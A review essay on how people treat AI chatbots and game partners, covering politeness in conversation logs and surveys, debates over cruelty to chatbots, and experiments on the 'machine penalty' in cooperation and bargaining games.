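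Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, studied 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between two people, each at least seven turns long. Users softened their language with hedges, apologies, thanks, "please" and indirect requests very slightly more than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT's replies showed far more emotional warmth than users' messages.

The main measure was accommodation, meaning how closely each message matched the one before it. It averaged similarity in vocabulary, rates of small grammatical words, use of courtesies, and emotional tone. People who get along tend to become more alike in these ways. In both sets of conversations, matching dropped sharply over the first 10 to 20 percent of the exchange. After that, it held steady between two people but kept declining between users and ChatGPT.

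The measure tracks how closely the two sides match, not how polite they are, so this drift doesn't show that users grew ruder, and ChatGPT drifted further than they did. Users' matching fell over the course of only 52% of conversations and rose in 48%. Hedges and apologies went with closer matching between people but with less matching when they came from ChatGPT. This is only a correlation, and the two sets of conversations differ in other ways, since the human pairs were chatting about general topics with reading material to hand, while ChatGPT's users mostly had requests to make. Still, it suggests that people may return a machine's courtesy less readily than one another's.

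Surveys give a much more flattering picture of chatbot users than these records do. On 7 November, TechRadar's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) reported that finding and added that some people even apologise. Ten days later, the site's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reported that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted their chatbots.

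The surveys count people who have ever done something, or who think of themselves as doing it, while the logs count how often it happens. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, 0.9% of conversations were rude. If every conversation had that chance of being rude, a user would have about one chance in three of having been rude at least once after 45 conversations. Similarly, if 6% of conversations are polite or deferential, a user would have about a 70% chance of having been polite at least once after 20. Rudeness surely clusters in a minority of users, and people may exaggerate their manners when asked, so the close match with the surveys is partly luck. But the arithmetic shows that most people can truthfully say they thank chatbots even if most conversations contain no thanks.

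### Why people bother

In a December 2024 survey by Future, the company that publishes TechRadar, 82% of people who were polite to AI said they did it because it felt polite, EnterpriseAM reported. The other 18% were afraid that AI might one day become sentient and hold them to account. Those two answers add up to 100%, so no one was recorded as hoping for a better reply, perhaps because of how the survey asked the question.

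Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* describes research at Waseda University and the RIKEN institute in Tokyo, which found that polite prompts can improve a chatbot's answers and that excessive flattery can make them worse. The researchers recommended moderate politeness. Those results concern earlier models, and the benefit may not come from the courtesy itself. People who ask nicely may also explain more fully what they want. In Cambridge Blog's *rudeness without reckoning* (2025), a writer who tries to be nicer to AI observes that a curt "Do it over" gives it little information to work with.

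The timing of polite words is a better guide to motive than what people say in surveys. Someone who was polite to get better answers would say "please" in the first request and have no reason to thank the chatbot after its last answer. The users in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* did nearly the reverse, which looks like habit, much like thanking a bus driver on the way out.

Other people are polite for the sake of their own character. The Cambridge Blog writer is afraid of becoming a "short-tempered tyrant" with people, and worries about children who grow up watching adults be rude to chatbots. John Nosta, the founder of a think tank, told the magazine Dazed that he is courteous to AI to set the tone for how he wants to engage with it. This motive should keep people as courteous in the twentieth message as in the first. The decline in courtesy that Lazebnik and colleagues measured suggests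 that it doesn't govern most people's behaviour, or that they find it hard to live up to.

Doubt about whether a machine can feel is a different kind of reason to treat it well, and it applies much more to abuse than to a missing "please". The 18% in the Future survey were worried instead about what a later AI might do to them. The clearest example of concern for the machine itself is Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the change on 8 October, and the new version came into force on 12 November. The rule comes at the end of a list of rules against cruel conduct, most of which protect people from such things as bullying and harassment.

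*Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its ban on cruelty to Claude, its chatbot, applies only in extreme cases, where a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research tests are still allowed. Claude can respond to abuse by ending the conversation, but will not do so if the person seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic gave this ability to two of its models in August 2025 as part of what it called exploratory work on model welfare.

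As Goa complains in the title, the company has not said exactly what the rule protects. Opinions on AI consciousness differ widely. Goa reports that one Claude model put the probability of its own consciousness at 15–20%, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. Users have a reason to avoid pointless cruelty even if this question is unsettled, because such cruelty has no benefit that could outweigh even a small chance of harm.

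The British government's guidance on using AI, by contrast, recommends not saying "thank you" to it, according to *Rząd doradza* on the Polish site Telepolis.pl. This advice doesn't conflict with Anthropic's ban, since a person can leave out the thanks without being cruel, but both set out what others expect of people when they talk to a machine. If norms specific to machines take hold, they will need normative expectations of this kind as well as private habits.

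### Does rudeness to machines spread to people?

People who worry about character assume that how we treat machines carries over to how we treat people. In *Does Claude Feel The Whip?*, Regev (2026) argues that it does. The paper opens with BadClaude, a joke program that lets users crack an animated whip across the chatbot's window, interrupting its reply and ordering it to work faster. Regev laughed at it, then became uneasy for the people using it, not for Claude.

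The argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people have no direct duties to animals but should not be cruel to them, because cruelty to animals hardens people towards other people too. Regev adds that the FBI began tracking animal cruelty in 2016 because it often precedes violence against humans, and that children who learn swear words in the playground tend to repeat them at the family dinner table.

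The analogy between abusing animals and abusing machines is weaker than it looks. A person who tortures a dog knows that it is suffering and continues anyway, and that willingness to cause suffering may be what later leads them to hurt people. Someone who swears at a chatbot while believing that it feels nothing has not shown that willingness. Animal cruelty may also be linked to violence against people because both come from a violent disposition, which appears first with whatever victim is nearest. If so, banning animal cruelty would not change the person's disposition.

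Violent video games are the closest precedent, and Regev concedes that the evidence on them weighs against carry-over. After decades of research, the American Psychological Association found insufficient evidence that such games lead to violent behaviour. Regev answers that players have no relationship with the strangers they run over in a game, while people have come to rely on chatbots as tutors and confidants, so being cruel to a chatbot may affect them more. This conjecture is reasonable and can be tested. If it is right, carry-over should be stronger among people who confide in a chatbot than among people who use it to tidy up spreadsheets.

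Gambino and colleagues raise a similar worry based on the theory of scripts. If people use their scripts for machines long enough, they may start applying them to one another, so that "we may treat people like computers". They suggest this as a possibility for research and offer no data. Their theory also gives a reason for doubt, because having separate scripts for machines can keep the two kinds of conduct apart. Someone who is rude to a smart speaker may still be gentle with guests. If carry-over happens, it will most likely begin where the cues are the same, as when people type messages to colleagues and chatbots into very similar boxes.

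A survey showing that people who are rude to chatbots are also rude to waiters would not establish that one causes the other, because rude people are presumably rude to both. To test whether the way people treat chatbots affects how they treat other people, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to be courteous or curt with chatbots for weeks, then observe how they treated someone who did not know which group they were in.

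Designers have tried to make people more polite by building devices that require good manners. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) cites an experiment in which users had to wake a voice assistant with a polite word such as "Please" instead of "Hey". This requirement made them behave less politely. Perhaps people treat a compulsory "please" as a way to activate the device, and then feel no need to say another.

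## What changes when people know their partner is a machine?

People's manners toward chatbots are a poor guide to what they will do for a machine when money is involved, because being blunt with a chatbot takes nothing from anyone. To measure obligation, researchers have people play games for real money and vary whether players believe their partner is a person or a machine. In most of these experiments, people share or cooperate less with a supposed machine. This machine penalty appears even when the "machine" is secretly a person, so it cannot be caused only by how machines play.

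### Fifty rounds with a disguised partner

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online. Half played another participant and half played a program called S++. The researchers misled some players in each half about their partner, so 170 people knew they were playing a person, 180 were playing a person but thought it was a bot, 188 knew they were playing a bot, and 160 were playing a bot but thought it was a person.

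The program S++ learns within a few rounds which strategies work against a given partner. It rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives a lapse and punishes prolonged defection. Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and in 41% with another person. The program did better mainly because cooperation between two humans declined as the game went on, while S++ kept its partners cooperating at a steady rate.

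The program lost that advantage when people knew what it was. They cooperated about ten percentage points less than people who took it for a human, and the program did worse than a human partner for most of the game. It drew level by the end only because cooperation between humans had fallen so far. People who wrongly believed that their human partner was a bot also cooperated less.

In the first round, when players knew only their partner's label, it made no reliable difference to cooperation. In the second and third rounds, players were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, regardless of its earlier moves. If people expected bots to defect, they should have defected from the start, so the delay looks more like a reluctance to return cooperation. But the first-round estimate is imprecise enough that a gap as large as the later ones could have gone undetected. In the second round,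 the partner's opening move affected players' choices about twice as much as the label did.

Part of the penalty in later rounds may come from the program's own reaction to defection. S++ starts with a target of three points a round, the score for mutual cooperation, and lowers it when partners defect. The lower the target, the less it does to establish cooperation. The target fell further with partners who knew S++ was a program, so people who defected early probably ended up with a less cooperative partner.

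The researchers also told another 190 players that, according to the data, people do better when they treat a bot as they would a person. These players behaved just like those told only that their partner was a bot. The advice was probably sound, since players who cooperated more with the program tended to earn more. But players were not told whether the bot would cooperate, so the advice's failure does not show whether they distrusted the bot or felt they owed it nothing. The researchers did not ask players what they expected, which would have helped settle the question.

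### ChatGPT deciding for a person

Outside the laboratory, an AI often acts for someone who will gain or lose by the result. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) studied this situation in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, an experiment with 3,552 people. In the main part, 2,905 of them played five games in pairs: the ultimatum game, a trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and two coordination games. ChatGPT was available to make decisions for one player in each pair. The two human players received the money even when ChatGPT made the decision.

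In the simplest version, chance determined whether the partner or ChatGPT made the partner's decisions, and the other player made one choice for each case. People chose less cooperatively for the ChatGPT case in all five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated when ChatGPT decided, compared with 57% when the partner did. In the trust game, 62% trusted the other side when ChatGPT decided, compared with 73% when the partner did, and those who received money returned about 8% less. Offers in the ultimatum game were about 7% lower. Dvorak and colleagues estimate that if both players treated each other this way, they would earn about 6% less on average, with losses ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

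This design may exaggerate the gap, since asking people to choose for a human and then for an AI suggests that the answers should differ. But it cannot account for the whole penalty, because the penalty also appeared in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, where each player heard only one description of one partner.

In another version, the partner could secretly hand decisions to ChatGPT, and the other player made a single choice without knowing who was deciding. Partners delegated 42% of these decisions. Players suspected that partners were delegating, and when asked how far they thought others would do so, they answered 2.85 on average on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet they cooperated as much as people who knew they were facing a human. On an index combining all the decisions that affected the pair's earnings, they scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 towards a known human and 0.65 towards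 a known AI.

That result is hard to explain if people weigh probabilities. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of facing ChatGPT, and who would treat it worse than a person, should have treated the partner worse than a known human but better than a known machine. Players seem instead to have treated the partner as human unless someone told them otherwise. This fits Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people follow a rule when they recognise a situation as the type it covers. An exchange with an uncertain partner still looks like an ordinary one between two people, and only a clear label changes that.

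The quality of ChatGPT's play doesn't explain the penalty either. Another 647 people struggled to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones, even when offered a bonus for doing so. The penalty also didn't change when ChatGPT was meant to decide as the partner would, based on the partner's answers to seven questions about their personality, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. It was no smaller among people who had used ChatGPT before, and it was larger among those who found the AI's decisions hard to predict.

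### Three humans and a label

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) went further and used only human players. The 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over ten rounds. In each round the group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start of the round and steadily lost value until it was worthless after two minutes, so haggling cost everyone money. At the end, each player received their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

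The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but players never saw their own label, so those labelled AI had no reason to start out bargaining differently from anyone else. Yet in groups that contained both labels, they earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled human.

Players with the AI label earned less in this game, both because they were left out of deals more often and because they got worse terms when included. Worse terms accounted for about 71% of the shortfall and exclusion for 29%. These players were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, against 88.2% for the others, and when included they earned about 87 pence rather than £1. They earned less even in deals that all three players accepted. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, women also earned less than men, but mostly because the other players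 left them out. A rule that only guaranteed everyone a place in the deal would therefore do little for players with the AI label.

Players offered opponents labeled as AI worse terms from the start. When players labeled as human faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.3 of the 12 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI." Players who didn't know they were labeled as AI made similar offers, averaging 3.2 and 2.6.

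The difference in earnings stayed about the same over ten rounds of bargaining among the same three people. If proposers had begun with a mistaken belief that an AI would drive a hard bargain or refuse to cooperate, they had time to learn otherwise. But they may have believed that an AI would accept whatever it could get. Players with the AI label often did accept less, perhaps because delay was so expensive, so successful low offers would have confirmed that belief.

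Godazgar and colleagues also tested whether the gap narrowed when people thought the AI was acting for a human. They told some groups that the AI players were autonomous agents, and others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16.0 pence a round in the groups told about autonomous agents and 14.8 pence in those told about possible delegation. The data are consistent with delegation cutting the gap by as much as half or widening it by more than 40%, so they don't clearly show that it helped, but they don't rule it out. The delegation wording was also rather mild. One line in the instructions mentioned that a person might be behind the AI, but the on-screen label still read "AI" in every round.

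About 9% of players said afterwards they had doubted whether the AI players were really AI, which would tend to make the measured penalty slightly too small. A bigger worry is that nearly a third of the people who joined a group do not appear in the analysis, mostly because they or someone in their group dropped out. Godazgar and colleagues do not know whether players with the AI label were more likely to drop out. If they were, the worst-treated players may be missing from the results.

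### How large is the penalty?

The size of the penalty depends on the task. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies in which the human and machine partners performed equally well. It measured each difference in standard deviations to put results from very different experiments on the same scale.

The penalty was largest for behaviour meant to benefit the partner, such as sharing money in a dictator game, at 0.65 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person facing a human would be more generous than about 74% of people facing a machine. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, also found that people gave more money to a human than to a computer. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, moral engagement, which includes moral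 acts and feelings of guilt, was 0.38 standard deviations lower towards machines.

But Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference in how readily people took risks that depended on their partner (0.02 standard deviations), and only a small and uncertain one in strategic choices in economic games (0.09, with a margin from about zero to 0.18). By comparison, the ten-point drop that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found is about 0.2 standard deviations, and the shortfall in the bargaining game was 0.44. None of the combined studies used generative AI, because the search ended in February 2024 and the few such studies it found did not meet the criteria. The drop in trust that Dvorak and colleagues found with ChatGPT may therefore be something new, or it may come from asking people to compare the two partners directly.

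These averages also combine experiments that handled the machine's winnings differently. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviews the instructions used in more than 160 earlier studies and reports that the studies differed drastically in what happened to this money and in what participants knew about it. A player who keeps money from a machine may believe they are taking it from a person, from the experimenter or from nobody.

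### Low expectations or weak obligation?

People can defect in the prisoner's dilemma because they expect their partner to defect or because they feel little obligation to cooperate. If a player moves last and already knows that the partner has cooperated, expectations no longer matter, so a player who keeps the money must feel little obligation to share it. In a pure coordination game, two players earn money only by making the same choice. Neither can profit at the other's expense, so if people do worse with a machine, it must be because they find its choice harder to predict.

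Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran games in which one player moved last, and asked players what they expected their partner to do. In their trust game, the first player could stop at once, leaving each player with $0.60, or let the second player decide. The second player could then give each of them $1.40, or take $2 and leave the first player with nothing. Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% shared the money with a human, but only 34% shared it with an AI. Yet about as many had expected the AI to trust them (83%) as had expected a human to (79%).

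The researchers found the same thing in games where both sides chose at once. Among players who expected their partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a human but only 54% with an AI. The instructions said the AI was being developed to reason much as humans do, which might have raised players' expectations. When the researchers repeated the trust game without that description, players still expected the AI to cooperate and still exploited it. They did the same when the AI earned money for an institution.

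The main results of this kind can be sorted by what the player's choice depended on:

| Game and move | What the choice mainly depends on | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | Expectation | 69% | 60% | Dvorak and colleagues |
| Stag hunt | Expectation | 77% | 70% | Dvorak and colleagues |
| Stag hunt | Expectation | 86% | 80% | Karpus and colleagues |
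| Trust game, first move | Expectation | 73% | 62% | Dvorak and colleagues |
| Trust game, first move | Expectation | 74% | 78% | Karpus and colleagues |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both | 57% | 49% | Dvorak and colleagues |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both | 49% | 36% | Karpus and colleagues |
| Trust game, last move | Obligation | 75% | 34% | Karpus and colleagues |
| Reciprocity game, last move | Obligation | 43% | 22% | Karpus and colleagues |

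In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Defecting brings a smaller, safe payment. Someone who expects their partner to cooperate therefore earns less by defecting, but still finishes ahead of the partner. Karpus and colleagues used the game to test whether people defect against machines just to beat them. Few did, so rivalry is not the main reason for the penalty.

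Karpus and colleagues invented the reciprocity game because motives in an ordinary trust game are unclear. The first player may trust out of self-interest, and the second may feel no debt to someone who only hoped to profit. In the new game, the partner risks money to help the player, with no chance of earning more than by stopping. The player then chooses between $1 each and $2 for themselves. Even after this help, people were about half as likely to share with an AI as with a human. Each group had only about 50 players, so the exact figures are uncertain.

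The largest gaps are in the rows where only obligation matters, which is good evidence that people feel less bound to return a machine's cooperation than a person's. Low expectations may also play a part. Karpus and colleagues found no significant difference in the stag hunt, but their six-point gap is almost the same as the seven-point gap that Dvorak and colleagues found with many more people. Only expectations can explain the nine-point gap in the coordination game with ChatGPT. People may well find a language model harder to predict than an AI that the researchers have described as reasoning like a human.

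The other experiments cannot separate the two explanations. A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma might defect for either reason, and the program's reactions complicate later rounds. In the bargaining game, a proposer might make a low offer because they think an AI deserves less or because they think it will settle for less. Godazgar and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The lower offers to ChatGPT in the ultimatum game are ambiguous for the same reason.

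### How much weaker is the obligation?

A drop from 75% to 34% sounds like a collapse, but it may reflect a fairly modest change in how much people care. Economists often describe a player who is ahead of their partner as acting to maximise

(1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff,

where β measures how much weight they give to the partner. A player with a β of zero is purely selfish. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, which also reports an experiment with 1,198 people, estimates an average β of 0.35 towards another human. Someone with that β would give up about 53 pence to raise the partner's payoff by £1.

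Under the formula, an equal split of $1.40 each in the trust game is worth $1.40, and taking all $2 is worth 0.65 × $2, or $1.30. A player with an average β would therefore share by a small margin, and anyone with a β below 0.30 would take the money. If many people have a β close to 0.30, a small drop in the weight they give to a partner would switch many of them from sharing to taking. In the reciprocity game the threshold is 0.50, above the average β, which fits the finding that most people there kept the money even from a human. The estimates come from a different group of people playing different games, so this is only a rough check.

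In the same experiment, people who were behind their partner gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff, whether the partner was a human or a machine. Any tendency to share less with machines should therefore come mainly from people who are ahead or have a chance to get ahead.

People can still object to getting less than their partner when that partner is a machine. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* reports that participants in a 21-round ultimatum game rejected unfavourable offers more often when they came from an AI than when they came from a human, even though rejecting them meant giving up money. People may expect a machine to follow the norm of fairness while feeling less bound by it themselves.

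### Guilt and the idea of a debt

If people feel less obliged to a machine, they should also feel less guilty about taking advantage of it. Karpus and colleagues found that players who kept all the money after their partner's kind move in the reciprocity game reported much less guilt if the partner was an AI. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier in *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (2016).

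The guilt people report after a decision is weak evidence of why they made it. Players who took the money may have played down their guilt to justify themselves, which is easier when the victim is a computer. Fewer players exploited a human than exploited an AI, and the two groups may have been different kinds of people. A stronger test would be to ask players, before they choose, how guilty they expect to feel, and see whether their answers predict their choices.

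People may not feel guilty because nobody seems to get hurt. A self-driving car, for example, shows no anger when a driver cuts in front of it. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may also see a machine's cooperation as a different kind of act. On this view, a person who shares has put someone else's interest ahead of their own, so the other side owes them something. A machine that cooperates has only done what its designers built it to do, so people owe it no favour in return.

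If people treat machines worse because there is no victim, they should behave better when a machine's loss is visibly someone else's loss, however mechanically the machine behaves. If the reason is instead that machines make no sacrifice, evidence that the machine gave something up should help more than the presence of a person behind it. The experiments with ChatGPT and with supposed delegates suggest that a vague human beneficiary is not enough to remove the penalty, but neither varied the sacrifice.

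*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) found that Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did. Since the study compared only two countries, guilt could be the cause of the difference in cooperation or just another sign of it.

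## When do people treat a known machine as fairly as a person?

Some players outside Japan have also treated a known machine as well as a person. Researchers have found a smaller machine penalty, or none, when people could talk with the machine first, when it played fairly, when a person received its winnings, or when players saw only what their whole group had done.

When an experiment finds that people cooperate as much with machines as with humans, the result is hard to interpret, because the usual gap between the two is sometimes too small to detect even in an ordinary game. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), people playing the prisoner's dilemma cooperated 52% of the time with humans and 49% with AI agents, a difference that chance could easily produce. To show that a condition removes the gap, an experiment must therefore also find a gap without that condition.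 Even then, people may cooperate equally with both because they fear punishment rather than because they feel an equal obligation.

### Talking first

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in university laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham. They told some that their partner was a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and others that it was another participant. Everyone played seven games. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so games lasted five rounds on average. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round and mutual defection earned 17, while a lone defector got 37 and a lone cooperator got nothing. Each point was worth 8 pence, and people earned an average of £14.89, including £5 for turning up.

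People who could not talk to the chatbot cooperated with it in 49% of rounds. The rate was 84% with three minutes of typed chat before each game and 85% with chat before every round. Pairs of humans who chatted before every round cooperated in 76%. The higher rate with the chatbot than with human partners was not quite statistically significant, and the gap shrank to three points in the last three games. The safest reading is that people who could talk cooperated with the chatbot about as much as with a person.

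It is less clear that talking closed a gap, because no human pairs played without chat, and they might also have cooperated in about half of all rounds. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, chat before the game raised cooperation between humans by 53 percentage points, compared with the 35 points Anwar and Georgalos found with the chatbot. But players in the earlier experiment saw each other's moves through a signal that was wrong one time in ten, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

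The versions being compared also differed in some unintended ways. The researchers ran the chatbot conversations in Lancaster and the other two versions in Birmingham, because they had run out of volunteers in Lancaster. They expected the change of city to make no difference, because both laboratories recruit similar students. Human pairs had 40 seconds to chat before each round, while people talking to the chatbot had 120, to allow for its slower replies.

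A selfish player had good reason to cooperate in this game. Steady cooperation over five rounds earned 150 points, while defecting at once against a partner who then defected for good earned 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four). Judging from the shares that Anwar and Georgalos report for each kind of message, the chatbot threatened to punish defection in about 95% of its chats before a game. Nobody in the human pairs made such a threat. So the chats may have raised cooperation mainly by changing what people expected the machine to do, without necessarily making them feel that they owed it anything.

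Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which simple rule best fitted each player's moves. Among those who chatted with a human before every round, the most common rule was tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move), which fitted 40% of players, while 15% cooperated unconditionally. Among those who chatted with the chatbot, 40% cooperated unconditionally and none played tit-for-tat. The researchers conclude that people reciprocate with humans and cooperate unconditionally with the AI.

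The evidence for unconditional cooperation is limited. Unconditional cooperation and conditional rules such as tit-for-tat call for different moves only after somebody has defected, and only 16% of rounds in the chatbot games with repeated chat came after a defection. The rise in unconditional cooperation, from 15% to 40%, could be due to chance. Other conditional rules, such as defecting for good after a single betrayal, fitted just over half of the chatbot's partners. The evidence that tit-for-tat disappeared is much stronger. People may have stopped using it because the chatbot rarely let them down, in which case their behaviour would be closer to relying on a dependable device than to generosity.

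Talk could increase cooperation with machines even before fluent chatbots existed. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of S++, the program that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used in their 50-round games, that could send and understand 19 preset messages. In the final study, with 66 volunteers and three different games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between two people and between a person and the program. The program sent more threats and expressions of hate than people did, and people sent more praise. The screen did not show whether a partner was a person or the program, and many players could not tell. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can talk people into cooperating, but not how people would have treated the program had they known what it was.

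### A machine that plays fair

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct claim to have removed the penalty. The experiment told its 1,152 participants truthfully whether each partner was a person or a machine. They played a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds, with a new partner each round, and exchanged short messages before each choice. Some played other people, and the rest played agents built on large language models. The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. A "cooperative" agent tried to help its human partner, a "selfish" one pursued only its own payoff, and a "fair" one balanced its own interest against the common good, with a slight preference for its own.

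People cooperated with the fair agents almost as much as with other people, and the difference of 0.11 standard deviations could be due to chance. They cooperated much less with the cooperative agents (0.52 standard deviations below the human level) and less still with the selfish ones (0.97 below). Because a gap appeared with two kinds of agent but not the third, this design meets the test that Anwar and Georgalos's cannot. Partners changed every round, so none could retaliate, and defecting always paid more.

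The kindest agent did worse than the fair one, which sometimes broke its word, and players' expectations of one another may explain why. The researchers paid players to guess accurately how often others in the same version of the experiment had cooperated. People who faced fair agents guessed highest, above even those who faced humans. People who faced cooperative agents were split, with some expecting others to return the kindness and the rest expecting them to exploit it. In Bicchieri's terms, the fair agents, unlike the cooperative ones, produced a shared empirical expectation. These guesses were the best predictor of whether a player cooperated, although players who had decided to cooperate may have assumed that others were like them.

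The result does not fully match how people treat other people. Fair agents reached agreements to cooperate more often than human partners did, but people generally broke agreements with agents more often than agreements with humans. Equal cooperation may therefore combine more promises with a weaker sense of being bound by them. Players who met one agent after another may also have felt that they were dealing with a single program, much as students in 2022 may have assumed that two computers shared their data. If they expected to meet that program again soon, they had a selfish reason to treat it well.

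*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports a similar result from a prisoner's dilemma. When a partner proposed to cooperate and then kept to it over repeated trials, about 60% to 80% of participants also proposed cooperation, committed to it and cooperated, whether the partner was a person or an AI.

A record of good behaviour is not enough without conversation, however. In the 50-round games, knowing that S++ was a program reduced cooperation, even though the program was good at sustaining it. Anwar and Georgalos's chatbot opened nearly every game by cooperating, with or without chat. When people could not talk to it, cooperation still broke down in 64% of games, and in 99.6% of those the person defected first. With experience, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, but remained far below the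 level in games with chat.

Conversation may work faster because people learn from it at the start what they would otherwise have to learn by being punished. Sanctions can also help. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, studied groups in which people believed that all their partners were machines. According to Mutzner and colleagues' summary, the power to punish raised cooperation but left a machine penalty, and only punishment combined with rewards removed it. Sanctions change which choices benefit people, so this result, too, is better evidence about behaviour than about obligation.

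### Somebody who receives the money

People who give money to a machine often do not know where it goes. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis tested how much this matters in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*. In the dictator game, people were almost twice as willing to share with a machine when they knew another person received its earnings as when they were told nothing about where the earnings went, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. Those told nothing tended to believe whatever made it easier to keep the money.

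An invented example shows why such beliefs can matter so much. Suppose Ana's social preference, the weight she puts on another person's payoff, is close to the average, so she values a dollar for someone else at 50 cents for herself. She moves last in Karpus and colleagues' trust game and can either share, which gives each player $1.40, or take $2 for herself. With a human partner, sharing is worth $1.40 plus half of $1.40, or $2.10, to her, so she shares.

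Now suppose Ana's partner is a machine. She cares nothing for the machine itself, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that a person will receive its money. Sharing is now worth $1.75 to her, $1.40 plus 35 cents for the chance that a person benefits, so she takes the $2. She would have to be at least 86% sure that a person benefits before she shared. Her concern for people hasn't changed, but doubt about who benefits is enough to make her keep everything. An honest instruction that a person will receive the money can lead her to share again.

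Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested a human beneficiary in a game with more room for strategy. At the University of Osaka, 78 people bargained over 100 points, each worth ¥40, in ten separate rounds. One player made an offer, the other could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. At each new stage, the first player's share kept 60% of its value and the second player's kept only 40%.

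The researchers divided the participants equally among three versions. In the first, participants bargained with one another. In the second, they bargained with an agent running on GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would count towards nobody's pay. In the third, they also bargained with an AI agent, but each participant had an even chance of being paid what an agent had earned against somebody else instead of their own earnings. Points conceded to the machine could therefore become another participant's pay. The researchers did not point this out, to avoid hinting at the result they hoped for, but most participants understood the rule.

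People accepted a larger share of an AI's unfair offers when its earnings could go to a person, but they offered it about the same amount. They accepted 86.0% of unfair opening offers (those below 50 points) from an AI whose points went to nobody, 97.6% from an AI whose earnings could go to a person, and 85.3% from humans. Their own opening offers averaged 38.2 points to the AI without a beneficiary, 38.3 to the AI with one, and 41.7 to humans. They offered humans an equal split 27 times in 130 offers, but did so only 9 and 11 times with the two kinds of AI.

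In this game, refusing an unfair offer punished the other side but meant losing many points oneself. Someone who turned down 40 points, proposed an equal split and got it would have only 20 points after the delay, while the other side's earnings would fall from 60 to 30. A person might give up 20 points to punish an unfair partner. But if the partner is a machine whose earnings may go to a stranger, refusing could take points from someone who had nothing to do with the offer. Fewer refusals of machines' offers therefore look like concern for that person.

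The evidence is limited, though. There were 18 refusals in one version and 3 in the other, with 26 people in each, so a few stubborn participants could have produced much of the difference. The payment rule probably did not cause the fall in refusals. Under that rule, people's own choices affected their pay only half the time, so refusing cost them less money on average and should have become more common.

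Offers probably stayed the same because proposers make them partly to avoid refusal. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would settle on 16 points immediately. Almost everyone offered much more, even to the AI, which turned down nearly a fifth of unfair offers. A proposer who offers what they expect the other side to accept has no reason to offer more when a beneficiary is added. In the dictator game, where nobody can refuse, adding a beneficiary made a large difference.

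Other experiments have found a smaller reduction in the penalty against machines when a machine acts for a person. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' games cooperated less when ChatGPT decided, even though they knew that a human would get the money. Godazgar and colleagues found no clear reduction in the penalty when they described AI bargainers as possible delegates. These results do not contradict the findings about beneficiaries. Dvorak and colleagues did not test a version in which the machine's money went to nobody, so concern for the beneficiary could already have reduced the penalty they measured.

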